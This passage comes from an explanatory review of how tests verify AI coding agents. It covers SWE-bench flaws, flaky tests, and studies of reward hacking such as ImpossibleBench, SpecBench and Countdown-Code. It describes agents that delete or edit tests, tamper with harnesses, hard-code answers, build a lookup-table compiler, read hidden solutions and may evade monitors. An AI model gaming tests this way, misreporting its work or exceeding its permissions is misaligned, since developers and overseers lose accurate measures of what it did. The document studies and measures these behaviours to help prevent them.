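| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

The first drop, from 55 to 18 for GenProg, came from faulty test scripts. Some checked that the program exited with code 0, which normally signals success, but didn't check its output. A program that did nothing and exited normally could pass. The second drop, from 18 to 2, came from test suites that covered too little.

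Most of the plausible patches, including 104 of GenProg's 110, had the same effect as deleting code or making the program return or exit early. If the failing test exercised a feature that few other tests covered, deleting the feature was enough to pass the tests. Some patches removed security checks or introduced new memory errors.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, the last system in the table, to show how little a passing result meant. Kali can only remove functionality, yet it did at least as well as the three systems it was compared with. The researchers did not recommend it for repairing programs, though they thought its deletions could help developers find the faulty code.

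They then corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again on those defects, but it produced no patches. In the formula, better tests had reduced w to almost zero, but p was also close to zero, so there was nothing to accept. Stronger tests can stop a loop from reporting false success, but the system must still be able to find a correct repair.

The tests also gave GenProg little guidance. Most defects had only one failing test, so no intermediate score could show that a patch was getting closer to a fix. Most SWE-bench tasks likewise have a single test for the issue, but a language model can also use the issue text, the surrounding code and what it learned in training. Extra information already helped in 2015, when Prophet, which learned the features of successful human patches and tried patches with those features first, correctly fixed 14 of the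 105 defects.

In 36 of the 105 "defects", developers had deliberately changed what the program did rather than fixed a bug. A repair system could have learned of these changes only from the tests.

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) studied the same problem in small C programs that students wrote for assignments. It used one set of tests to guide the repair and an independent set to judge it. When a program already passed most of its tests, the repair tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them.

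Smith and colleagues found that human beginners overfitted too, and that the automated tools did no worse than the beginners. Overfitting can therefore happen without random search or machines, whenever someone changes a program to satisfy a set of examples without fully understanding what it should do.

### Whether maintainers would merge passing patches

The most direct evidence on current coding agents comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues and decide whether they would merge each one. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and all those in the main analysis had passed the benchmark's tests.

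Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches without revealing where they came from. The projects had merged all of these patches years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of issues, its adjusted score would be 50%.

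After this adjustment, the models' scores were still an average of 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even allowing for noise in their decisions. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

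The reviewers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: the patch did not properly solve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Only the first two mean that the tests accepted incorrect behaviour. Many of the rejections were for poor quality, and some of those patches may have worked correctly, so the result does not show that half of the patches were wrong.

The mix of these reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but reviewers also found more passing patches that failed to solve the issue. The step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. Higher test scores can therefore reflect more correct code, more wrong code that passes, or both.

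The study's limitations could have skewed its results in either direction. The maintainers could not run the projects' automated checks, though they knew the patches had passed a test-based grader. They may also have recognised some of the human patches. The agents had no chance to revise their work after a review, which human contributors normally get. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of producing acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study is also a year old.

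### Tests that reject correct code

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. The sample was small and not random, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) suggests that tests that reject valid patches are more common among the hardest tasks.

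The company audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, choosing those that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the implementation that the description did not mention.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour that the description did not request.
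- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, belongs to the first group. The issue is a request for a diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. An agent that solves the issue without creating a function of that name fails before the tests check what its code does.

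A task from the mathematics library SymPy is an example of the second. The original pull request fixed three issues in one function, and its tests cover all three, but the benchmark gives the agent the text of only one. Models often fix that issue correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

Both problems come from using tests for a purpose their writers did not intend. A contributor writes tests to check one change, usually after discussing that change with maintainers, and has no reason to allow for every other valid solution.

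The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, which were ones that a strong model often failed. If none of the other 362 tasks had such flaws, the rate for the full benchmark would be about 16%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated that rate at between 5% and 10%. The audit also provides little evidence about wrong patches that pass, because it concentrated on failures.

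OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgement. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task. The researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the full set), and the engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

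*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. This range is lower than OpenAI's partly because OpenAI also counted tasks that are too easy to pass. The second audit is useful support because OpenAI has a commercial interest in how its models score, though the post is one person's work.

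OpenAI also checked SWE-Bench Pro for tests that let wrong code pass, which it had not done in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. In some tasks, the tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. The true figure may be higher because the first filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and tasks that accept incomplete solutions produce fewer failures.

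### How an over-strict test misdirects the loop

The effect of an over-strict test depends on whether the agent can see it. A hidden test, as in SWE-bench, gives the loop no feedback and only makes the final score too low. If the pylint test were visible, the agent would see from the error message that the program could not import `get_annotation`, and it could add a function with that name. That would take one extra pass and do little harm.

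Passing visible tests can also make the program worse. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports tests that require a typo in the program's output or check something unrelated to the task. The team, which develops the Qwen models, found these tests while preparing programming tasks for training. An agent that corrects the typo fails the test and can pass only by putting the typo back. With the SymPy tests visible, an agent would have to make two changes that nobody had asked for in order to pass.

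Rejecting correct code also makes it more likely that a loop will accept wrong code. Let f be the chance that the tests reject a correct program. The selection formula becomes:

```
correct share of accepted code = p × (1 − f) / [p × (1 − f) + w]
```

If the tests reject half of the correct programs for the easy tasks above (p = 0.30, w = 0.05), the share of passing programs that are correct falls from 86% to 75%. If the tests reject nearly all of the correct programs, almost every program that passes is wrong.

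Stroebl and colleagues consider false rejections less of a problem, since an agent can generate more programs until a correct one passes. That works if the tests accept some correct programs and almost no wrong ones. Otherwise, each unnecessary retry gives wrong code another chance to pass. In a loop that revises the existing program, the agent may also break code that was already correct during such a retry.

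Repeated failure can be a sign of a bad test. When the Qwen Team had a model attempt a collection of tasks several times, low-quality tasks were much more common among those it never solved than among those it solved often. An agent that has failed many times should therefore consider whether the test is wrong, but it should not use that possibility as an excuse to ignore a valid failure.

Automated review can help with this, but it is far from reliable. The Qwen Team built a reviewer that reads the task, explores the code and runs commands. Measured against human judgements, its best F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 95% for judging whether the instructions were clear but only 81% for judging whether the tests matched them. The reviewer had the correct patch when it scored 81%, but a developer using an agent to fix a new bug would not have one.

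Even hidden tests written to be thorough can have bugs. Stroebl and colleagues left out 28 MBPP tasks because every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it. The main cause was an error in how the extended tests compared very large numbers.

### Flaky tests

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. Its result may depend on the timing of two processes, random numbers or a slow network. Tests that fail only on a certain operating system or version of Python are a related problem, and OpenAI lists them among the faults of the original SWE-bench. Those failures repeat on a given machine, but they too can be unrelated to the agent's edit.

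Rare random failures add up in a large test suite. If each of 50 tests independently fails by chance in 1% of runs, a correct program passes the whole suite only about 61% of the time. In the other 39%, a loop that requires every test to pass sends the agent back to fix a fault that does not exist. The error trace may be detailed and point to a real line of code, which makes an unnecessary edit more likely.

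When a test fails at random, the next run will probably pass regardless of what the agent changed, and the agent may then conclude that its edit fixed the problem. The needless edit stays in the program, and a wrong explanation may go into the notes for the next session. A harness that returns to the last passing checkpoint after every failure will also sometimes discard a good edit because a test failed by chance.

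Wrong code can also pass a test by chance. Suppose a program has a timing bug that makes a test fail in 80% of runs. If the agent makes ten edits that do not affect the bug and runs the test after each one, the test has an 89% chance of passing at least once. A loop that stops at the first pass will therefore usually end with the bug still in the program.

Running the tests several times before changing anything helps find unreliable ones. Gao and colleagues included a historical bug in their repository experiments only if its tests gave the same results three times in a row. This removes the least reliable tests, but a test that fails in 10% of runs still has a 73% chance of passing all three.

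Repeated runs also cannot show whether the randomness comes from the test or from the program. An agent can safely rerun a test that occasionally fails because it uses a slow network. But if a test occasionally fails because two parts of the program write to the same file at once, the program has a bug, and rerunning the test until it passes hides that bug. To distinguish these cases, the agent has to find out why the test failed.

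## When the agent satisfies the tests instead of the task

Most of the wrong programs described so far passed because no test covered the case they got wrong. An agent can also pass by targeting the tests instead of the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of success without accomplishing the intended task. The special case for 1900 in the leap-year function is a small example.

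### Forms of test gaming

The simplest form is special-casing, in which the program checks whether its input appears in the tests and, if so, returns the expected answer without computing it.

An agent that can edit the tests may change an expected value, loosen a comparison or delete a failing test instead of fixing the code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a developer who complained that an AI assistant "just casually deleted my test file".

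Agents can also tamper with the scoring, for example by changing the script that runs the tests and reports the result. Subtler methods leave the tests and the script alone. Zhong and colleagues found programs whose return values counted as equal to anything, and others that counted how many times a test had called them so they could return different outputs for the same input.

Looking up the answer is harder to classify. An agent may find the original fix online, in the project's history, or in a file it was not supposed to read. This inflates its benchmark score, because the benchmark is meant to measure whether the agent can work out the fix itself. But the patch may be correct, and it might still be useful to a developer who needs the bug fixed.

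### How training can teach shortcuts

Developers train many coding models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the steps in its rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward depends on passing tests, training strengthens whatever led to a pass, including a shortcut.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reviewed one of its own models' attempts at training tasks to look for such shortcuts. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories, since these could reveal the fix, and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. The table shows how common six behaviours still were, and how often attempts containing them passed.

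| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the test harness | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

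Attempts that involved tampering passed less often than average, but tampering may still help, since an agent may resort to it mainly on tasks it cannot solve. Attempts that retrieved the solution were rare but passed more often, so a reward based only on tests would tend to make retrieval more common.

The Qwen Team then trained the model with a monitor that checked each attempt's commands, file edits and network use for known shortcuts and reduced the reward when it found one. A reviewing agent regularly searched recent attempts for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list. The team used three versions of SWE-bench to compare the resulting model with one trained without the monitor.

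Without the monitor, an average of 28.6% of attempts passed the tests with a flagged shortcut and 40.2% passed without one. With the monitor, the figures were 0.6% and 60.5%. The total pass rate was therefore 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it, so anyone who looked only at the test results would have chosen the model that relied more on shortcuts.

However, the same kind of monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so a shortcut it did not detect would count as honest work in these figures.

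### A small amount of cheating in the training data

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a simpler experiment where they could measure cheating exactly. The task comes from the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers and a space for its answer, and another with the test. It can solve the problem, or it can change either file so the test passes anyway. A separate check, which does not affect the reward, determines whether the answer solves the original problem.

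OpenAI's o4-mini first wrote about 16,000 solutions to be used as training examples. Following common practice, the researchers kept only the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, and the filter could not remove them because it relied on the same test.

Eight smaller open-weight models then went through reinforcement learning. Only two learned to cheat without the examples, but several others also did when given them. These others almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, so an evaluation just before it would have given little warning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating in 96.3% of its answers when it always chose the most likely next token.

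The examples also influenced how models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had trained on them, almost always rewrote the test to accept any answer. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to one it could reach. Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to cheat, so the contamination did not affect every model.

Cheating carried over to other programming tasks in a different form. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's HumanEval programs that passed the visible tests, a monitoring model judged 3% to be cheating before training and 38% after. Most of the programs it flagged had the visible tests' answers written into them.

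Removing the cheating examples before training kept cheating near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other remedy in the study. Reducing the reward for detected cheating also worked and let the model keep improving at the real task.

The experiment's prompt probably encouraged cheating. The model was told to return edited versions of both files, and that it would earn a reward only if the test passed and the answer followed the required format. The prompt did not forbid changes to the test. The results show how training can lead a model to exploit a loophole more often, but not how often commercial models cheat.

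### SpecBench and the gap between visible and hidden tests

An agent that builds a whole program has more ways to pass tests without finishing the job. SpecBench, released in May 2026, measures this on 30 systems programming tasks. The tasks range from a JSON parser, about 1,500 lines long in the benchmark's own solution, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, and the agent can run them as often as its budget allows. The hidden tests combine features. For a database, visible tests might separately check that it can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A hidden test might do all three in one query. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as follows:

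```
Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate
```

If a program passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones, the gap Δ is 38 percentage points. The researchers argue that a program that follows the specification should have no gap, because the specification says that users will combine the features and the benchmark's own solution to each task passes both sets of tests.

The agents tested were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. In most settings, scores on the visible tests came close to 100%, while scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between the two was roughly 43 to 48 points with each of the three search strategies described earlier.

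The gap grew with the size of the program, measured by the number of lines in the benchmark's solution. In the body of the paper, the 90th-percentile gap, which nine in ten runs stay below, grew by 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, or about 8 points for every doubling. The abstract gives the tenfold figure as 28. These figures describe severe cases, but the average gap also grew.

Program size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor guide to any single result. Still, the largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

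Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps because they scored about the same as weaker ones on the visible tests but higher on the hidden ones. Even the strongest models had a gap. Zhao and colleagues measured strength with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge and a crude measure of programming ability.

### More search and more tests

Longer search did not reliably close the gap. With AIDE and Linear, the typical gap grew in later steps, and the largest gaps often widened. With Autoresearch, which keeps the best version so far, the typical gap changed less but did not disappear. Extra steps gave agents time to fix real faults, but also to add narrow repairs for individual visible tests.

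An earlier study by the same team, included in the paper's appendix, found a similar pattern when agents had to speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. The visible score measured the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden score measured the speed of training a whole AI model that used it. After 10 steps, the kernel had become faster but training had not in 26.4% of tasks. That share rose to 57.8% after 100 steps.

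The study counts all of these cases as reward hacking, which is too broad, because a kernel may account for so little of the total work that a legitimate improvement to it makes no measurable difference.

In SpecBench, adding visible tests that combine features produced mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. More tests seem to help when the agent can already build a feature but has no sign that it is missing.

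### The compiler that memorised its tests

The clearest case of exploitation in SpecBench came from Codex on the C compiler task. A compiler translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Codex instead ran the visible test programs through a compiler already on the machine and saved their output in a table of about 2,900 lines. When its own compiler received one of those programs, it looked up the saved output and produced a program that printed it.

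One AIDE run produced a lookup table that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE chose the lookup table because it had the higher visible score, so its search strategy contributed to the failure by discarding the more useful program.

### Incomplete work and exploitation

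A large gap can come from incomplete work rather than cheating. In another SpecBench run, an agent built a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It had written separate code for joining, grouping and filtering, and the parts did not share the information they needed to work together. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate reward hacking. When they inspected programs by hand, they found that incomplete work of this kind was much more common than deliberate exploits, which were rare.

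Ordinary mistakes can produce a gap without any exploitation. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly in 95% of tests, and its mistakes are independent. It passes 95% of the tests that check one feature, about 77% of those that combine five and about 60% of those that combine ten. The gap is then about 18 points with five features and 35 with ten. Larger programs usually have more features to combine, so this could also explain part of why the gap grows with code size.

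Zhao and colleagues themselves report a gap in a program that nobody had fitted to their SpecBench tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000-line program, Claude's C Compiler, under what they describe as continuous human supervision. Its developers had checked it against an established collection of over 900 C programs. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted instead of reporting an error. The missing error checks had gone unnoticed because the established collection did not test for them, so it is hard to see what the agent exploited.

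Khalifa and colleagues write that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking", because ordinary bugs can have the same result. As an example of reward hacking, they describe a program that checked for the two lists in the visible tests, returned the expected number for each, and returned zero for anything else. As an example of an ordinary bug, they describe a program that used a general method to add up periods of time that might overlap, but made a mistake in handling overlaps that the visible tests happened not to expose.

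Both programs pass the visible tests and can fail the hidden ones, so Δ doesn't distinguish between them. Someone has to read the code or the record of how the agent wrote it to tell them apart. Δ is therefore better understood as a measure of how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality. A user who needs a working database may care more about that overstatement than about its cause, but the cause matters to a developer deciding how to train the next model, because a missing skill and a learned shortcut require different remedies.

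### Tests that contradict the task

ImpossibleBench separates the two by making it impossible to pass the tests honestly. Zhong and colleagues took tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench and had a model change the tests to contradict the written task. In one version, a single test expects the wrong answer. For example, a test of the leap-year function might require 2023 to be a leap year. In the other, two tests require different outputs for the same input.

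Under the instructions, the written task took priority over the tests, and the agent was not allowed to modify the tests and had to stop and explain if it found a faulty one. A model that followed these instructions would score zero. The researchers removed SWE-bench tasks whose altered tests passed with the original human fix or with no change, which left 349 tasks in each version. The LiveCodeBench set had 103 tasks in each version.

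GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong answer, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong answer. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%.

Contradictory tests provide stronger evidence that an agent is satisfying the tests instead of the task than a single test that expects an odd answer. A model may take the single test as a correction to the task, even though its instructions say otherwise. But no ordinary program can satisfy two tests that require different answers to the same question.

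The model's intent can still be unclear. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a program from using two outdated setting names, but the altered test gave preference to one of them. The model passed the test and described the result as backward compatibility, meaning older settings would still work. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was a deliberate excuse or a misunderstanding. A monitoring model accepted it as legitimate.

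Models also differed in how they cheated. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated by editing the tests in more than 79% of cases. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including special-casing and values that counted as equal to anything.

More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps. These results are compatible because a stronger model leaves less of a program unfinished but may also be better at finding a way past a test it cannot pass honestly.

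The test-feedback loop itself made cheating more common. Letting agents submit several times, with feedback after each failure, raised the cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. It also raised the average pass rate on ordinary ones from 80% to 83%. Another attempt can help an agent find either an honest repair or a shortcut, but only a shortcut can succeed when the test is wrong.

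Newer models still cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) reports cheating rates of 78% to 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on ImpossibleBench. On EvilGenie, another benchmark for reward hacking, the same four models cheated at most 2% of the time. A model's cheating rate therefore depends on the kind of task.

### What developers and evaluators report about current models

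METR encountered the problem while trying to measure the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI released in 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task.

In a June post, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The post defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task does not allow. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

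The estimate of the model's ability depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each of the three ways to count cheating has a weakness. Counting every case as a failure can make the estimate too low, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives credit for work the model did not do. Excluding those cases removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three resulting estimates robust. It concludes from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

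OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. OpenAI's own account is consistent with METR's. R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.

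Benchmark scores for other current models may also partly reflect shortcuts. Cursor, which develops its own models, compared SWE-bench scores under the standard harness and a stricter one. On the multilingual version, the score of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting fell from 91.2% to 82.0% under the stricter harness. The differences were generally larger for newer models, but smaller for OpenAI's GPT models. Cursor's Composer 2.5 had the largest difference in the study, on SWE-Bench Pro. Cursor says, against its own commercial interest, that the model's standard score mixed coding ability with access to known fixes.

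Some developers report improvement. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, less than every earlier model, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 45.0%.

OpenAI reports a larger change for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. Exceeding permissions is related to gaming a test suite but is not the same, because an agent can write a special case for a test without leaving its own project.

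The zero is also OpenAI's own measurement, and the news site Transformer describes it as "seemingly perfect". METR had warned in June that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour in later models could mean they had learned to avoid detection. A test of this kind cannot rule that out for Astra, although OpenAI's figure does not show that it happened.

### What instructions against cheating achieved

Telling an agent not to cheat takes little effort, and several of these studies measured the effect. The table compares cheating rates when agents were told not to cheat with rates when they were given a looser instruction or none. For *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, the table uses the vaguest of four warnings.

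| Test | Model | No or looser instruction | Instruction against cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench, contradictory LiveCodeBench tests | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| ImpossibleBench, contradictory LiveCodeBench tests | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| ImpossibleBench, contradictory SWE-bench tests | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| ImpossibleBench, contradictory SWE-bench tests | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Anthropic's impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
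| Anthropic's impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% |
| *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* | GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% |
| *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% |

Both ImpossibleBench prompts told the model not to modify the tests. The stricter one also told it to look for faulty tests and, if it found one, to stop and explain the fault rather than shape the code to pass. The stricter prompt nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short programming problems but had a much smaller effect on tasks in whole repositories.

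Giving the agent an alternative to passing the tests helped more on repositories. When Zhong and colleagues let models end the task by requesting human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Success on ordinary tasks fell only slightly. An agent has no such option when a test is wrong and the loop accepts only a passing result.

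*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* tested how specific an instruction has to be to stop an agent from looking at the answers. Roth and colleagues added a folder containing the solution and the hidden tests to each of 89 command-line tasks, then recorded whether the agent opened those files. They tried four warnings, ranging from a general request to avoid unintended solutions to an explicit ban on reading the folder. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks with no warning, 15.9% with the vaguest one and 5.7% when the warning mentioned a possible information leak. It never opened them when told not to access files with solutions or tests.

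Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often with the vague warning than with none, though the researchers tried each combination of task and warning only once, so the increase may be due to chance. The model still opened them in 16.3% of tasks after an explicit ban on reading the folder. In one task under the same ban, GLM-5.2 ran the scripts in the folder, reasoning that the instruction had only forbidden reading them.

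The figures for runs without a warning need some caution, because agents that read the files may not have known this was forbidden. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicated that agents should not explore it, but the text they reproduce only describes the contents. In one run, Claude Opus 5 disclosed in its final report that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. This disclosure made the problem easier to correct than if the agent had concealed it.

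Developers can rarely identify the loophole in advance, so Roth and colleagues consider the vaguest warning the most realistic. With that warning, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 opened the files about half as often as with no warning, but GPT-5.6 Sol still opened them in roughly one task in six and GLM-5.2 in roughly one in four.

A model trained not to cheat can still fail to learn the task. Khalifa and colleagues added a ban on modifying the test to the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Cheating fell below 20%, but the stricter version of the ban also reduced the share of problems the model really solved to zero. With the milder version, the model solved about 40%.

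The researchers also tried the opposite approach, called inoculation prompting. During training, the prompt told the model about the loophole, and the model used it almost every time. When they later removed the description of the loophole from the prompt, the model almost stopped cheating. However, the method held back real problem-solving early in training, and that ability only partly recovered.

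Asking agents to review their own work gave inconsistent results. In the earlier study of kernel speed by Zhao and colleagues, having agents check their history for signs of reward hacking after every improvement in the visible score reduced the rate of hacking from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second set of tasks, such as scheduling and packing problems, the same kind of review raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. In both cases, the search still used the visible score to choose which version to keep.

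## When the agent writes the tests it must pass

Many programming tasks reach an agent without a failing test. A bug report usually describes the problem in words, and the project's existing tests pass because none covers the bug. The test-feedback loop then has no failure to work from, and its stopping rule is already met. To use the loop, the agent must first write a reproduction test, which fails because of the bug and should pass once the bug is fixed.

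Models differ widely in how often they write their own tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 runs in which six models attempted the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. In the harness, mini-SWE-agent, testing edge cases is recommended but optional. Kimi K2 Thinking created new test files for 97.6% of the issues, Claude Opus 4.5 for 83.6% and GPT-5.2 for 2.4%. GPT-5.2 still resolved 71.8% of the issues, compared with 74.4% for Claude and 63.4% for Kimi. The test-file count excludes existing tests and short checks typed at the command line, so GPT-5.2 may have tested more than its figure suggests.

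### One misreading in both the code and the test

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that fails only when it receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this condition may repair the ordinary case and then write a test with a non-empty list. The test passes, and the agent concludes that the bug is gone. More tests from the same agent may not help, because it can overlook the empty list in all of them.

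An agent can also misread a bug report and write a test that expects the wrong result. Suppose a user reports that the leap-year function treats 1900 as a leap year, and the agent concludes that century years are never leap years. It changes the function to exclude them all and writes a test that expects False for 2000. The test passes, but the function is now wrong for 2000. The code and the test agree because the agent based both on the same mistaken rule, not because it cheated.

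Having a second model do the check reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a separate model that judged the finished code still accepted some wrong programs.

### How good the generated tests are

Some agent-written tests check very little. An assertion makes a test fail if a condition is false, while a print statement only displays a value. Chen and colleagues counted both in test files written by five models and found more prints than assertions for each model. For the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 prints and 5 assertions. Printed values can help with diagnosis, as they did for the Chart-24 bug, but the model has to identify which values are wrong. If it has misread the request, it may accept an incorrect value.

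Researchers often judge a generated test by whether it fails on the original code and passes after the developers' fix. Tao and colleagues found that, with one attempt per SWE-bench Verified issue, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote such a test for 87.8% of issues, Codex-5.3 for 61.0%, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 22.2%. *REAgent* (2026) reports average rates between 23% and 46% for its own system, compared with 13% for a model that writes tests without further guidance. These rates can overstate test quality, because a test that covers only half of an issue can still meet the criterion.

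### Running the test with and without the patch

An agent working on a new bug does not have the developers' fix, but it can run its test with and without its own patch. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this differential verification. If the test passes both times, it never triggered the bug, so passing is not evidence that the patch fixes it. In the leap-year example, a test checking that 2023 is not a leap year would pass both times.

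The researchers built a search around this check. It tries up to eight combinations of a place to edit and an approach to the repair, and scores each patch as follows:

| Result of the agent's reproduction | Score |
|---|---|
| Fails without the patch and passes with it; existing tests pass and the reproduction runs the changed lines | 1.2 |
| Fails without the patch and passes with it, but one of the two further checks is missing | 1.0 |
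| Passes with the patch, with no usable result without it | 0.3 |
| Passes both with and without the patch | 0 |
| No usable result | 0 |

A score of 1.0 or more ends the search. When the reproduction passes both times, the search also stops trying that location.

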